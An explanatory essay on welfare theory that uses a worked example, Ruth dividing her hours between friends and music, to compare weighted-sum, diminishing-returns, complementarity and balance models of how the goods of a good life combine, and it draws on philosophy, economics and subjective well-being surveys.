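# Complementarity, diminishing returns and balance among the components of a good life

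## Substitutes, complements and the parts of a good life

A good life seems to have several parts. Friendship, pleasure, knowledge and achievement appear on most lists of them, and a person can have plenty of one and hardly any of another. Philosophers and economists have asked whether a surplus of one good can make up for a shortage of another, whether each good is worth less the more of it a person already has, and whether an even mix is better in itself than a lopsided one.

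Suppose Ruth has ten free hours a week, which she divides between seeing friends and making music. Unless stated otherwise, an hour with friends gives her one unit of friendship and an hour at the piano gives her one unit of music. If she spends all ten hours on music, there are two separate questions. One is whether the tenth hour adds as much to her life as the first. The other is whether each hour of music is worth less than it would be if she had friends. The tenth hour might add less because nine came before it, whether or not she has friends, and music might be worth less to her without friends even if every hour of it adds the same amount.

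### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as examples of what might make a life valuable for the person living it. On Hooker's account in *The Elements of Well-Being* (2015), money, medicine and sleep are not part of well-being, because their value lies in what they lead to. Here, a "welfare good" is anything that in itself makes a life better for the person living it.

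Theories of well-being differ over what the components of a good life are. Hedonism holds that well-being consists in pleasure minus pain. Desire theories hold that it consists in getting what one wants, even if one never finds out. Objective-list theories hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better even if they bring no pleasure and the person does not want them. Perfectionism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it develops the capacities central to human nature. Hybrid theories hold that things like friendship and knowledge benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

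Philosophers disagree about how many welfare goods there are. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, points out that a perfectionist with a long list of human excellences may still believe in only one basic good, since every item is on the list because it is a human perfection. Each theory has its own consequences for how goods combine, which need separate treatment. For now, Ruth's friendship and music can both count as welfare goods.

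Even a settled list of the components of a good life would leave open how to combine them. Hurka (2019) considers a theory that counts both subjective goods, such as pleasure, and objective ones, such as knowledge, so that a life with only one kind lacks something of worth. Hurka doubts that this theory fully answers the objections to purely subjective or purely objective theories, because a life of nothing but mindless pleasure might still count as ideal if the pleasures were great enough. Whether it would depends on how much each additional unit of pleasure adds to the value of a life. If every unit adds the same amount, enough pleasure will outweigh the goods of any rival life, but if the additions shrink towards zero, it may never do so.

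### Trading one good against another

A welfare function is a rule for calculating how well a life goes from the amount of each welfare good in it. Suppose, to keep the numbers easy, that Ruth's welfare equals her units of friendship multiplied by her units of music. The four lives below then give her the same welfare.

| Friendship | Music | Welfare | Gain from one more unit of music | Extra music that makes up for losing one unit of friendship |
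|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 | no amount is enough |

The fourth column gives the marginal value of music, which is how much one more unit adds given what the life already contains. With four units of friendship another unit of music lifts Ruth from 12 to 16; with two, it lifts her only to 14. The last column gives the exchange rate, the amount of one good that makes up for the loss of one unit of another. It climbs steeply as friendship runs short, and at the bottom it breaks down altogether, since this rule gives a friendless life a score of zero however much she plays. (The bottom row is also out of her reach. It takes thirteen hours, and her feasible set, all the combinations she can actually have, stops at ten.)

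Economists draw such a table as an indifference curve. With friendship on one axis and music on the other, the curve joins all the combinations that are equally good, and its steepness at any point is the exchange rate there. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a textbook chapter, draws one for a worker called Karim, who chooses between free time and spending money. With fifteen hours of free time a day and €540 to spend, he would give up €94 for another hour. With nineteen hours and €282, he would give up only €32. Economists usually assume that curves flatten in this way, and where they do, a life partway between two equally good ones is better than either. For Ruth, a life with four units of friendship and three of music scores 12, as does a life with two and six. The life halfway between them, with three units of friendship and four and a half of music, scores 13.5.

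However, music has no diminishing returns in the table. If friendship stays at two units, every further unit of music adds exactly two to the total value, the hundredth as much as the first. The exchange rate still changes, because the value of each good depends on the amount of the other. A changing exchange rate therefore does not prove that either good loses value as its quantity increases.

Some philosophers would reject an assumption behind the table. A welfare function assumes that lives containing different goods can be compared, but Heathwood describes a radical form of pluralism on which each good is valuable in its own way, so that some comparisons fail and some losses cannot be compensated. Even different kinds of pleasure can seem to lack a common measure. Heathwood quotes Franz Brentano's remark that it would be foolish to say how many times greater the pleasure of a good cigar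 must become to equal that of a Beethoven symphony. The objection has some force against precise numbers but less against comparison itself, because people do make such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a well-paid job many miles from one's friends and family. Someone deciding whether to take that job weighs unlike goods against each other, if only roughly, and a welfare function is a simplified model of that weighing.

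### Helping to produce a good, and changing its worth

Two goods can affect each other in different ways. Suppose Ruth's friends are musicians, and she has ten hours to divide between seeing them and practicing the piano. An hour with friends gives her one unit of friendship. An hour of practice gives her one unit of music, plus a tenth of a unit for each hour she spends with friends. Each unit of either good adds one to her welfare. If she spends all ten hours practicing, her welfare is 10. If she spends five hours on each, she gets 5 units of friendship and 7.5 of music, for a total of 12.5, the highest she can reach.

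Suppose instead that her friends don't help her play, so an hour's practice yields one unit of music as before, but each unit of friendship makes each unit of music worth 0.1 more to her. Five hours of each now give five units of friendship worth 1 apiece and five units of music worth 1.5 apiece, which again total 12.5. The total is the same in both cases for every possible division of her hours, so nobody could tell the cases apart by watching how Ruth spends her week.

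Time with friends can bring a musician an extra benefit in two ways. Her friends may help her practice, or friendship may change what her music is worth. If a teacher gave her all the help with practice that her friends did, the extra benefit would disappear in the first case but not in the second. Only in the second case are friendship and music complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. In the first case, her friends only change what an hour can produce. Goods can also hinder each other's production. Hooker notes that obsession may help a person reach a goal while it drives away friends and crowds out pleasure.

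To separate what goods are worth from how they are produced, we have to compare lives only by the goods they contain. Hooker uses this kind of comparison to decide which goods belong on the list. He imagines two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one has more of some candidate good, and asks which is better for the person living it. He then checks whether a hidden difference in some other good explains the answer.

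Friendship is a hard case for the method because so many other goods come with it. In *The Best Things in Life* (2011), Hurka holds that the value of close relationships comes from the pleasure, knowledge, achievement and virtue they contain. In a review of the book, Kraut describes a person who understands physics deeply, has carried out large projects, is a moral example to others, enjoys it all, and is lonely. Kraut thinks it would be odd to tell this person that friendship has nothing further to offer. His reply seems right, and it gives some reason to include friendship as a separate variable in the welfare function.

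### Ranking lives and measuring the gaps between them

The scores in the table also depend on an unstated assumption that the welfare scale measures how much better one life is than another. A welfare scale could instead only rank lives, just as a list of finishing places shows who won a race but not by how much.

In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, Hicks and Allen (1934) argued that a person's ranking of options does not show how much more they prefer one option to another. Successive positions in the ranking could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or equally well 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, since any rising series fits the person's choices. Hicks and Allen therefore set marginal utility aside and built their theory on the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which a person is willing to exchange one good for another.

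One idea they had to give up was the accepted test for complements, which they traced to Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth. Under this test, two goods are complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. Ruth's numbers show that the test can give different results for the same ranking of lives. On the product rule, a fourth unit of music raises the score of a life with two units of friendship from 6 to 8, and that of a life with four units from 12 to 16. The extra friendship doubles the value of the music, so the goods are complements. If every score is replaced by its logarithm, the ranking stays the same, but the fourth unit of music adds the same amount to both lives, so the goods are unrelated. If each original score is instead replaced by 48 minus 48 divided by the score, the four scores become 40, 42, 44 and 45. The ranking is again unchanged, but the goods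 are now rivals, because the extra friendship halves the value of the music from 2 to 1.

The indifference curve stays the same under all this renumbering. On each of the three scales, Ruth needs six units of music to make up for the second unit of friendship. A ranking alone is also enough to find her best division of the ten hours, provided the results are certain. But whether the tenth hour of music adds less than the first, and whether music adds less in a friendless life, are questions about the size of a gain, and they have no answer without a measuring scale.

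Whether such a scale exists is unsettled. Baccelli (2024), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, reports the usual view that differences in utility have no definite meaning unless one assumes them or draws on richer information, such as choices under risk or over time. Economists commonly infer a person's welfare from their preferences among gambles. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions lead to a different measure, which captures the intensity of welfare but still rests on purely ordinal evidence. If that argument works, the gap between ranking and measuring is narrower than Hicks and Allen believed.

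A further doubt is whether the contributions of different goods can be added at all. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, observes that although masses add up, there seems to be no such thing as the hardness of a diamond plus the hardness of some talc. Nebel is discussing sums of well-being across people, but anyone who adds friendship's contribution to music's within one life must also explain what makes such a sum meaningful.

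### Four structures

With a measuring scale in hand, or at least on loan, the possible answers sort into four structures.

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. Ruth's welfare is some number times her friendship plus some number times her music, and each unit of a given good adds the same amount. The goods are then perfect substitutes, which means that one replaces the other at a constant rate and the indifference curves are straight lines. Unless the weights are equal, Ruth does best by spending all ten hours of her week on one good, which economists call a corner solution.

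With diminishing returns, a life's total well-being is still a sum of separate contributions, one from each good, but each contribution grows more slowly as the amount of that good increases. If music contributes the square root of the hours spent on it, the first hour adds 1 and the tenth adds about 0.16, however many friends the person has. Hooker accepts diminishing returns for every element of well-being and uses them to argue that friendship is more than a kind of achievement. If it were only that, a first friend would add little to a life already full of achievements, but Hooker holds that the friend would benefit such a life "hugely".

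That verdict is hard to resist, but it has more than one possible explanation. A first friend may add a great deal to any life, whatever else is in it, or the friend may matter so much here because achievements are worth more to someone with people around. The second explanation makes the goods complements, as in the product rule. The most extreme theories of this kind hold that goods benefit a person only in combination. Hooker attributes an influential version to Joseph Raz, for whom well-being lies in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. Hooker rejects it on the grounds that a drink to savour each night before bed would make a man's life go a little better, whatever he is or is not pursuing.

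The remaining structure treats balance as a good in addition to the goods it balances. The idea comes from Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987), which distinguishes the value of a well-rounded life from the practical advantages and disadvantages of trying to lead one. In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton compares an exceptional moral leader who has little time for knowledge, art or love with a person of moderate achievement in all of these, and stipulates that the two lives contain the same total of goods. The rounded life seems to Hammerton to be better for the person living it. Balance might even be worth some loss in the total, so that five units each of two goods would be better than three of one and eight of the other. The product rule gives the same ranking, by 25 to 24, without assigning balance any separate value, so preferring the even mix does not by itself show which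 structure explains the preference.

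## Why maximising a weighted sum favours a single good

On the linear view, Ruth's welfare is a weighted sum of her goods. Suppose she has ten hours a week, and each hour gives her one unit of either music or friendship. If x is her units of music and y her units of friendship, then x + y = 10. Suppose also that a unit of music is worth slightly more to her than a unit of friendship, so that her welfare is 1.1x + y. Since y = 10 − x, her welfare is 10 + 0.1x. Each hour she moves from friendship to music adds 0.1, however many she has already moved, so she has no reason to stop partway. Her welfare is highest, at 11, when she spends all ten hours on music and none on friendship.

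If the weight on music falls from 1.1 to 0.9, her welfare becomes 10 − 0.1x. Each hour at the piano now lowers her welfare by 0.1, so her best week contains ten units of friendship and no music. A modest change in one weight therefore switches her best week from all music to all friendship. A fall from 1.01 to 0.99 would have the same effect.

The reversal can happen even if Ruth's values stay the same. Suppose the weight on music stays at 0.9, but a better teacher raises the yield of an hour's practice from 1 unit to 1.2. An hour of music now adds 1.08 to her welfare and an hour with friends adds 1, so on the linear view she should stop seeing her friends altogether. Economists expect this behaviour with perfect substitutes. Macmillan's textbook figure *Consumer Choice Between Perfect Substitutes* shows a shopper called Cokie who buys only peanut butter cookies when chocolate chip cookies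 cost slightly too much, and switches entirely to chocolate chip when their price is slightly lower.

On the linear view, the reversal need not be alarming, because it makes little difference to welfare. If the true weight on music is 0.9 and Ruth acts on 1.1, her welfare is 9 instead of 10. Anyone who thinks a friendless life would be a far worse mistake than that has already rejected the linear view. Under the product rule, the friendless week scores 0 and an even split scores 25.

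### Why the best point is a vertex

Ruth's possible weeks form a line segment, and the best of them is at one end. With more goods and more limits, the feasible set becomes a polygon or a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and its vertices correspond to the ends of the segment. Gleich (2025), in *The Geometry of Simplex Method for Linear Programs*, states the theorem that if a linear objective has a best point on such a set, at least one vertex is a best point.

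If the set is bounded, every point in it is a weighted average of the vertices, just as five hours each of music and friendship is the average of ten hours of music alone and ten hours of friendship alone. Under a linear function, the score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the scores. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so no point can score higher than the best vertex.

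A mixed division can equal the best vertex, however. If friendship and music have exactly the same weight, every division of Ruth's ten hours between them scores 10, so all are optimal. On the linear view, a mixed life is then as good as a life devoted to one good, but no better. Even in this case, the simplex method, which Gleich's lecture notes explain, would give all ten hours to one good, because it moves from vertex to vertex until it finds a best one.

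A vertex can contain more than one good. Suppose Ruth's friends are free for only six hours a week and the weight on music is 0.9. She spends all six hours with them and the remaining four at the piano, and this combination is a vertex of her new feasible set. But she divides her time only because her friends' time is limited. If they were free for a seventh hour, she would spend that hour with them too and play the piano for only three.

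The number of limits also restricts how many goods the best life needs to contain. Gleich shows that a vertex has at most as many non-zero amounts as the problem has limits. A person who recognises twelve welfare goods, and whose only limits are a time budget and a money budget, can therefore maximise a weighted sum with no more than two of the twelve. A long list of goods does little to protect variety if welfare is a weighted sum of them.

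### How the feasible set changes the answer

So far every hour of an activity has yielded the same amount. Suppose instead that Ruth tires of whatever she is doing, so that h hours of either activity yield √(10h) units. One hour gives her about 3.2 units, and ten hours give her 10. She can reach any combination for which x² + y² is at most 100, and these combinations form a quarter of a circle. The curved edge is her frontier, where she can get more of one good only by giving up some of the other.

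With equal weights, she now does best by spending five hours on each activity. That gives her about 7.07 units of each good and a total of 14.14, compared with 10 at either end of the frontier. Her choice is also much less sensitive to the weights. With a weight of 1.1 on music, she would choose 7.40 units of music and 6.73 of friendship. With a weight of 0.9, she would choose 6.69 and 7.43. Lowering the weight from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore changes the amount of each good by less than one unit, whereas on the straight frontier it switched her entirely from one activity to the other.

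Her welfare function is still linear, so each unit of music or friendship is worth as much as the last. She chooses a mix because each extra hour she spends on either one produces less of it. A concave welfare function would also lead her to choose a mix, so a balanced week does not show that the goods themselves have diminishing returns.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) draws an outward-bulging frontier of this kind between feelings of excitement and feelings of security. In its framework, people use money, time, mental effort and emotional energy to produce the different aspects of their lives. People with the same frontier but different tastes choose different points on it. The frontier is illustrative rather than measured, and we have no reason to expect the same shape for every pair of goods.

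Practice can bend the frontier the other way. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that listening to music builds up "music capital", a stock of skill and experience that makes later hours of listening more productive. Suppose Ruth's hours have increasing returns, so that h hours of either activity yield h²/10 units. Ten hours still give her 10 units, but five hours give her only 2.5. With a weight of 1.1 on music, an even split scores 5.25, and all music scores 11. On the straight frontier the even split scored 10.5, so the loss from mixing has risen from 0.5 to 5.75. This larger loss is part of the case for specialising.

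Stigler and Becker point out that a practised listener may get more out of music while spending less time on it. In their model, time spent on music is more likely to grow with experience if people seek much more enjoyment from music when that enjoyment takes less time to get. The linear view treats goods as perfect substitutes, which is the extreme case of this responsiveness, so on that view time goes to what a person is skilled at.

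### Mixes that no weights can select

Ruth cannot get every mix she might want by adjusting the weights if the frontier curves inward. Suppose she has only three lives to choose from, and friendship always has a weight of 1.

| Life | Music | Friendship | Score if music's weight is 0.5 | Score if it is 1 | Score if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All music | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
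| All friendship | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under a weighted sum, the mixed life never scores highest. If music has weight w and friendship has weight 1, the mixed life scores 4w + 4, the all-music life scores 10w, and the all-friendship life scores 10. The mixed life beats the all-music life only if w is below two-thirds, and beats the all-friendship life only if w is above one and a half, so no weight puts it first. Yet neither of the other lives has more of both goods, and under the product rule the mixed life scores 16 while the others score 0.

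The mixed life never has the highest weighted sum because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through five units of each good. If it had six units of each, it would have the highest sum whenever the weight on one good was between two-thirds and one and a half times the weight on the other.

The general result comes from multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of pursuing several goals at once. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that if all the weights are positive, the point that maximises a weighted sum is always efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. The reverse, that every efficient point is best for some set of weights, is guaranteed only if the frontier has no inward-curving stretches. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point on the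 frontier "unsupported" if no weighted sum selects it.

Frommann (2026) illustrates the limit in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, using two artificial frontiers and 99 weights. The criteria are quantities to minimise, so the frontiers are mirror images of those for Ruth's goods. On one frontier, the weighted sum selected a range of compromises. On the other, which corresponds to an inward-curving frontier for goods, it selected only the two endpoints, switching between them as the weight changed. A multiplicative rule avoided the endpoints on that frontier and concentrated on balanced compromises, partly because its score is zero at either end, as Ruth's is under the product rule.

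Engineers have known about the problem for decades, and Frommann cites *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for developers who train language models on a fixed-weight sum of several rewards.

A person can sometimes overcome the limits of an inward-curving frontier by alternating between its extremes. If Ruth can spend one week entirely on music and the next entirely with friends, she averages five units of each good per week, which is more of both than the mixed life provides. It is then right to reject the mixed life, as maximising a weighted sum does. But alternating does not help when the options exclude each other, as two careers in different cities may, or when a friendship would not survive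 the weeks of neglect.

The result also assumes that the search finds the best point overall. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), which concerns the design of physical structures, notes that a weighted sum can still reach inward-curving stretches if the search stops at a local optimum, a point better than those near it. A limited search may therefore keep a mix that a more thorough search would discard.

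### Small changes and large ones

The linear view has advantages. It needs only one number for each good, and anyone can work out which trades it recommends. It is also correct if the exchange rates between goods really are fixed. Suppose 1.1 units of friendship always make up for the loss of one unit of music, whatever else Ruth's life contains. A rule requiring five units of each would then give her a welfare of 10.5, when a life with only music would be better for her, at 11.

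Even when exchange rates vary, a weighted sum can be a good approximation for small changes. Benjamin and colleagues relied on this in a survey that collected more than a million choices about 126 aspects of life, such as health, financial security and happiness. Respondents rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of one to eight points, such as a rise of four points in one aspect and a rise of five in another. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that the benefit of a change is its size multiplied by the marginal value of that aspect at the person's current level. This amounts to a weighted sum that applies only near the person's current levels.

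Under the product rule, the approximation can quickly become inaccurate. With five units of each good, Ruth has a welfare of 25, and the marginal value of each good is 5. A weighted sum that uses these marginal values as weights implies that she can swap friendship for music, unit for unit, without loss.

| Friendship swapped for music | Welfare by the weighted sum | Welfare by the product rule |
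|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 25 | 24.99 |
| 1 unit | 25 | 24 |
| 5 units | 25 | 0 |

The error is the square of the amount swapped, so a swap fifty times as large produces an error 2,500 times as large.

A weighted sum can also lead Ruth to shift time towards the right good, but to shift too much of it. Suppose she starts with four units of friendship and six of music, for a welfare of 24. The marginal value of friendship is then 6 and that of music is 4, so she should move some time from the piano to her friends. Moving one hour raises her welfare to 25. If she then recalculates the marginal values, she finds that they are equal and stops, but if she keeps the original weights, she moves the other five hours as well. By those weights, she should gain 12 in total, but she ends up with no music and a welfare of zero.

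With indifference curves of the usual shape, the approximation identifies losses more reliably than gains. If Ruth starts with five units of each good, where the two weights are equal, any life with a lower weighted sum is also worse under the product rule, but a life with a higher weighted sum may be better or worse. Six units of each good would raise her welfare from 25 to 36, while one unit of friendship and twelve of music would lower it to 12, even though the total number of units would rise from 10 to 13.

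The survey results show how treating local weights as permanent could go wrong. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that parents value an extra point of their children's health about 67 times as much as an extra point of an average aspect. That ratio may be a good guide to small choices, but if it were fixed, it would justify giving up 66 points of an average aspect for a single point of children's health. If sleep or friendships were average aspects, that could mean giving up most of a person's sleep or friendships. The estimate is based on choices about changes of eight points or fewer, so it cannot support a trade of that size. They also found that for many aspects, though not all, people who already had more valued another point less. Anyone using such estimates to guide large changes would need to measure the weights again along the way.

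## Diminishing returns within each good

Ruth can have reason to keep both music and friendship even if neither affects the other's value. Suppose she has ten hours, and each hour gives her one unit of either music or friendship. With x units of music and y units of friendship, her welfare is 1.1√x + √y. Both square-root terms are concave, which means that each extra unit of a good adds less to her welfare than the last.

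The marginal value of music is then 0.55/√x, and that of friendship is 0.5/√y. If Ruth spends nine hours at the piano and one with friends, more music adds welfare at a rate of about 0.18 an hour and more friendship at a rate of 0.5, so she should move time to her friends. As she does, the marginal value of music rises and that of friendship falls, and she stops gaining when the two values are equal. Setting 0.55/√x equal to 0.5/√y gives x = 1.21y. Since the hours add up to ten, her best week has about 5.48 hours of music and 4.52 of friendship.

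If the weight on music drops from 1.1 to 0.9, the best split becomes about 4.48 to 5.52. Ruth moves one hour, whereas under a weighted sum she moved all ten. Misjudging the weight also reduces her welfare less. If the true weight is 0.9 and she acts on 1.1, her welfare is 4.23 instead of 4.25, a loss of half a percent, compared with ten percent on the linear view. She also keeps time for her friends if she finds a better teacher. With a weight of 0.9, raising the yield of an hour's practice from 1 unit to 1.2 leads her to practise about 27 minutes more a week.

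Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a Prussian civil servant, published the rule behind these numbers in 1854. He wrote that a person with too little time for every pleasure should divide that time so that the "magnitude of each single pleasure at the moment it is broken off" is the same for all (translation from HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*). Gossen stated the rule for time, though economists usually apply it to money. Kurz, in *Wer war Hermann Heinrich Gossen (1810–1858)*, writes that Gossen was mainly concerned with how to divide scarce time among activities.

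With any number of goods, the best division of time gives every good that gets some time the same marginal value per hour. A good gets no time if even its first moments are worth less per hour than that. Under the square-root rule, every good with a positive weight gets some time, because its marginal value grows without limit as its amount approaches zero. A good can get no time under curves whose marginal value stays finite at zero. For example, if x units of music contribute the logarithm of 1 + x, and friendship follows the same curve, Ruth should spend all ten hours on music if its weight is at least eleven times that of friendship.

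A good can also get some time, but very little. Under the square-root rule, the best amount of time for each good is proportional to the square of its weight. If friendship had a tenth of the weight of music, Ruth would see her friends for six minutes a week.

### Other shapes of curve

How far the best mix moves when the weights change depends on how quickly marginal values fall. In the table, friendship follows the same curve as music but always has a weight of 1.

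| Contribution of x units, before weighting | Marginal value | Best hours of music at weight 1.1 | Best hours of music at weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| √x | 1/(2√x) | 5.48 | 4.48 |
| ln x | 1/x | 5.24 | 4.74 |
| 6x − x²/2 | 6 − x | 5.05 | 4.95 |

If the value of a good is the logarithm of its quantity, each doubling adds the same value, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from five to ten. A life with none of the good scores minus infinity, which is hard to believe for a good like music. When the goods have equal weights, adding their logarithms ranks lives the same way as the product rule.

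Even when each good has diminishing returns, a large amount of one can make up for the absence of another. If welfare is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of music and friendship, five units of each give a welfare of 4.47, and so do twenty units of music with no friendship. Ruling out such compensation requires a ceiling on the contribution of music. If x units of either good contribute 10x/(x + 5), which approaches 10 without reaching it, five units of each give a welfare of 10, and no amount of music alone can match that. Answering Hurka's worry that enough mindless pleasure might make a life ideal therefore requires a ceiling on the value of pleasure, or at least a very flat curve.

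The last row of the table shows the satiation point, six units, where marginal value reaches zero. If Ruth had fourteen free hours, she would spend six on each good and have two left over. Under this formula, total value falls after six units, so a seventh unit of music would make her life worse by half a point. A different curve might stay level instead. The difference doesn't matter for Ruth as long as she can stop when she likes, but it matters a great deal for someone who cannot stop, such as a carer who is never alone.

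Some goods may be worth nothing in small amounts. Suppose Ruth gets nothing from music until she has spent four hours on it, enough to play a whole piece, and that after this x hours contribute √(x − 4). With ten hours, her best mix is seven hours of music and three with friends, which scores 3.46, compared with 3.16 for friends alone. With only seven hours, equalising marginal values gives her five and a half hours of music and one and a half with friends, which scores 2.45, but spending all seven with friends scores 2.65. Equalising marginal values finds the best mix in both cases, but because music has a threshold, she also has to check whether that mix is better than giving up music. If she has fewer than eight hours, it is not.

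Other thresholds mark the point where a good becomes less urgent. If the first three units of friendship add 2 each and later ones add 0.5, while every unit of music adds 1.1, Ruth should spend three hours with her friends and seven at the piano. She should do the same if each unit of music adds 0.9. The marginal values of friendship and music are never equal in either case, because friendship's drops directly from 2 to 0.5 and music's lies between the two.

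### Less of the good, or less value in it

Each extra hour Ruth spends on music can add less to her welfare for two reasons. The hour may yield less music, for example because she is tired, or each unit of music may be worth less to her. If her tenth hour yields half as much music as her first, and each unit is worth half as much to her by then, the tenth hour adds a quarter as much to her welfare as the first.

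Gossen's account of diminishing returns mostly concerns how much pleasure an activity gives. His law, as HET Website translates it, applies to a pleasure that we continue "without interruption" until we have had enough. The tenth hour of a concert gives less pleasure than the first, but a unit of pleasure may still be worth as much as before. Adaptation has the same effect over months or years, as people get less out of an activity they repeat. People also tend to spend money on the most useful things first, so further spending benefits them less.

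Because these facts are familiar, the second claim, that each further unit of the good itself is worth less, looks more obvious than it is. The curve relating hours to welfare already includes diminishing returns, so applying them again to the resulting welfare counts them twice. If music's contribution to welfare is the square root of the hours spent on it, sixteen hours contribute four times as much as one. Taking the square root again reduces the ratio to two.

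People do seem to make the mistake of applying diminishing returns to welfare itself. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked subjects to judge the desirability of different distributions of money or years of life. The subjects gave less weight to differences at the high end of the scale. They also rated the utility of individual outcomes, and these ratings already reflected diminishing returns. Yet when Greene and Baron described the distributions in terms of those ratings, the subjects discounted the high end just as much as before. A preference for equality may explain part of this result, since the subjects were judging distributions, but the result is still a reason to distrust a bare intuition that the next unit of welfare matters less.

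The charge of double counting shows that we need to measure the amount of each good independently of its value, but it does not rule out diminishing returns. If we define a unit of friendship as whatever adds one point to a life, friendship cannot have diminishing returns, whereas it might if we measure it by the number of friends and how close they are.

### Pleasure, knowledge and friendship

Intensity is the natural independent measure of pleasure. Mathison (2018) reports in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that most hedonists think a pleasure's value is proportional to its intensity, while G. E. Moore held that equal increases in intensity add less and less value. Mathison compares twelve hours of the most intense pleasure imaginable with a lifetime of mild pleasures, such as backrubs and good meals, and judges that the twelve hours would not be preferable. This counts against the view that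 value rises faster than intensity, but Mathison leaves open whether the hedonists or Moore is right.

Even if Moore is right, his curve only relates the intensity of a pleasure to its value. A hedonist could accept it and still count every hour of equally intense pleasure the same, so that the thousandth hour of a mild pleasure would be as good as the first. Moore's view would then favour gentle pleasures over ecstatic ones, but it would give Ruth no reason to stop accumulating gentle pleasures and see her friends. She would have such a reason only if extra pleasure added less value the more her life already contained. This is harder to defend, because it is not clear what has been lost if the thousandth concert feels as good as the first.

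Relief from pain may have diminishing returns. Hurka, in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), and Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, ask whether goods and the corresponding evils count equally, and Mathison argues that pleasure and pain do not. Mathison draws on Jamie Mayerfeld, who judged twelve hours of severe torture to be worse than a whole life of low-level misery. If that is right, the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, so each further reduction in its intensity does less good. For example, if the badness of a pain were the square of its intensity, reducing the intensity from 10 to 9 would remove 19 units of badness, but reducing it from 1 to 0 would remove only one. Someone with an hour to spend on either relief or pleasure should therefore choose relief while the pain is severe and may reasonably choose pleasure once it is mild, even if pleasure has constant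 value.

Hooker's claim that every element of well-being has diminishing returns is easier to accept for knowledge, but testing it requires comparing equal amounts of knowledge, which are hard to identify. The fiftieth book about Rome adds less to a reader's life than the first, partly because it repeats the other forty-nine and so teaches the reader less. People also tend to learn the important things early, so later facts may be worth less because they are more trivial rather than because the reader already knows so much. Within a single subject, returns can even increase, as when the last step of a proof makes sense of all the earlier ones. Comparing whole subjects gives better support for diminishing value. A person who understands nothing about the world seems to gain more from learning biology than a person who already understands physics, history and economics equally well.

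Friendship gives the strongest case for diminishing returns. A sixth friend often adds less because six friends must share the same free evenings, which makes each friendship shallower. But even if the sixth friendship is as close as the first, the first still seems to matter more. One reply is that the first friendship also ends a person's loneliness, which is bad in itself. On this view, every friendship could have the same positive value. The advice to Ruth would hardly change, though, since she would still gain most from her first friend.

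These are all claims about amounts of the same good. *Diminishing Returns to Income Companionship* uses a similar name for a claim about the relative amounts of different goods. It counts subjective well-being, human development and justice as ultimate goods, and holds that the value of each depends on how scarce it is relative to the other two. On that view, one good can become more valuable merely because another becomes plentiful, which an additive view rules out.

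### Evidence about needs and social time

Psychologists have looked for both patterns in surveys of subjective well-being, people's own reports of how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, Tay and Diener (2011) used Gallup data on 60,865 people in 123 countries to examine needs such as food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Basic needs were most closely associated with how people evaluated their lives, and social support and respect with positive feelings. Each need's association with subjective well-being was largely independent of whether people had met their other needs, even when Tay and Diener accounted for income.

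An additive view predicts this independence. The study shows much less about the curve for any single need, because the poll used only a few yes-or-no questions for each. Someone with one person to rely on and someone with ten would both say they had somebody to count on.

*The declining marginal utility of social time for subjective well-being* (Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues, 2018) later used the same poll to study time spent with family and friends. In 166 countries, 243,075 people reported how many hours they had spent this way the day before. Up to five hours, each extra hour went with a rise of about 0.11 points in how people rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Beyond that, ratings did not change with further hours. A score for positive experiences, such as laughing or feeling respected, levelled off after three hours. In a separate survey of about 10,000 Americans, happiness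 levelled off after two and a half hours of socialising.

The effects were small. In a straight-line model, time explained less than 2 percent of the variation in either Gallup measure. Kushlev and colleagues also note that the Gallup question counted time spent in the same room without talking. But they found the bend in both surveys, and it remained when they controlled for age and sex.

To find out why the curve flattens, Kushlev and colleagues texted 168 students five times a day for a week, asking whether they were socialising, how they felt and how close they felt to others. Students who socialised more felt closer to people while doing so, but only until socialising took up about 39 percent of their reported moments. Extra time was strongly linked to better mood through greater closeness among students who socialised little, but not among those who socialised most. This is evidence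 about the first step, since extra hours added less closeness.

A second study, with 174 students, tested the second step. The relationship between closeness and general positive feeling grew weaker as social time increased (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence from a small sample, and the curves relating social time to positive feeling and life satisfaction were not statistically significant in the same study. The result also concerns only the good feeling that closeness brings, so someone who thinks friendship benefits people in other ways could accept it and still deny that friendship loses value.

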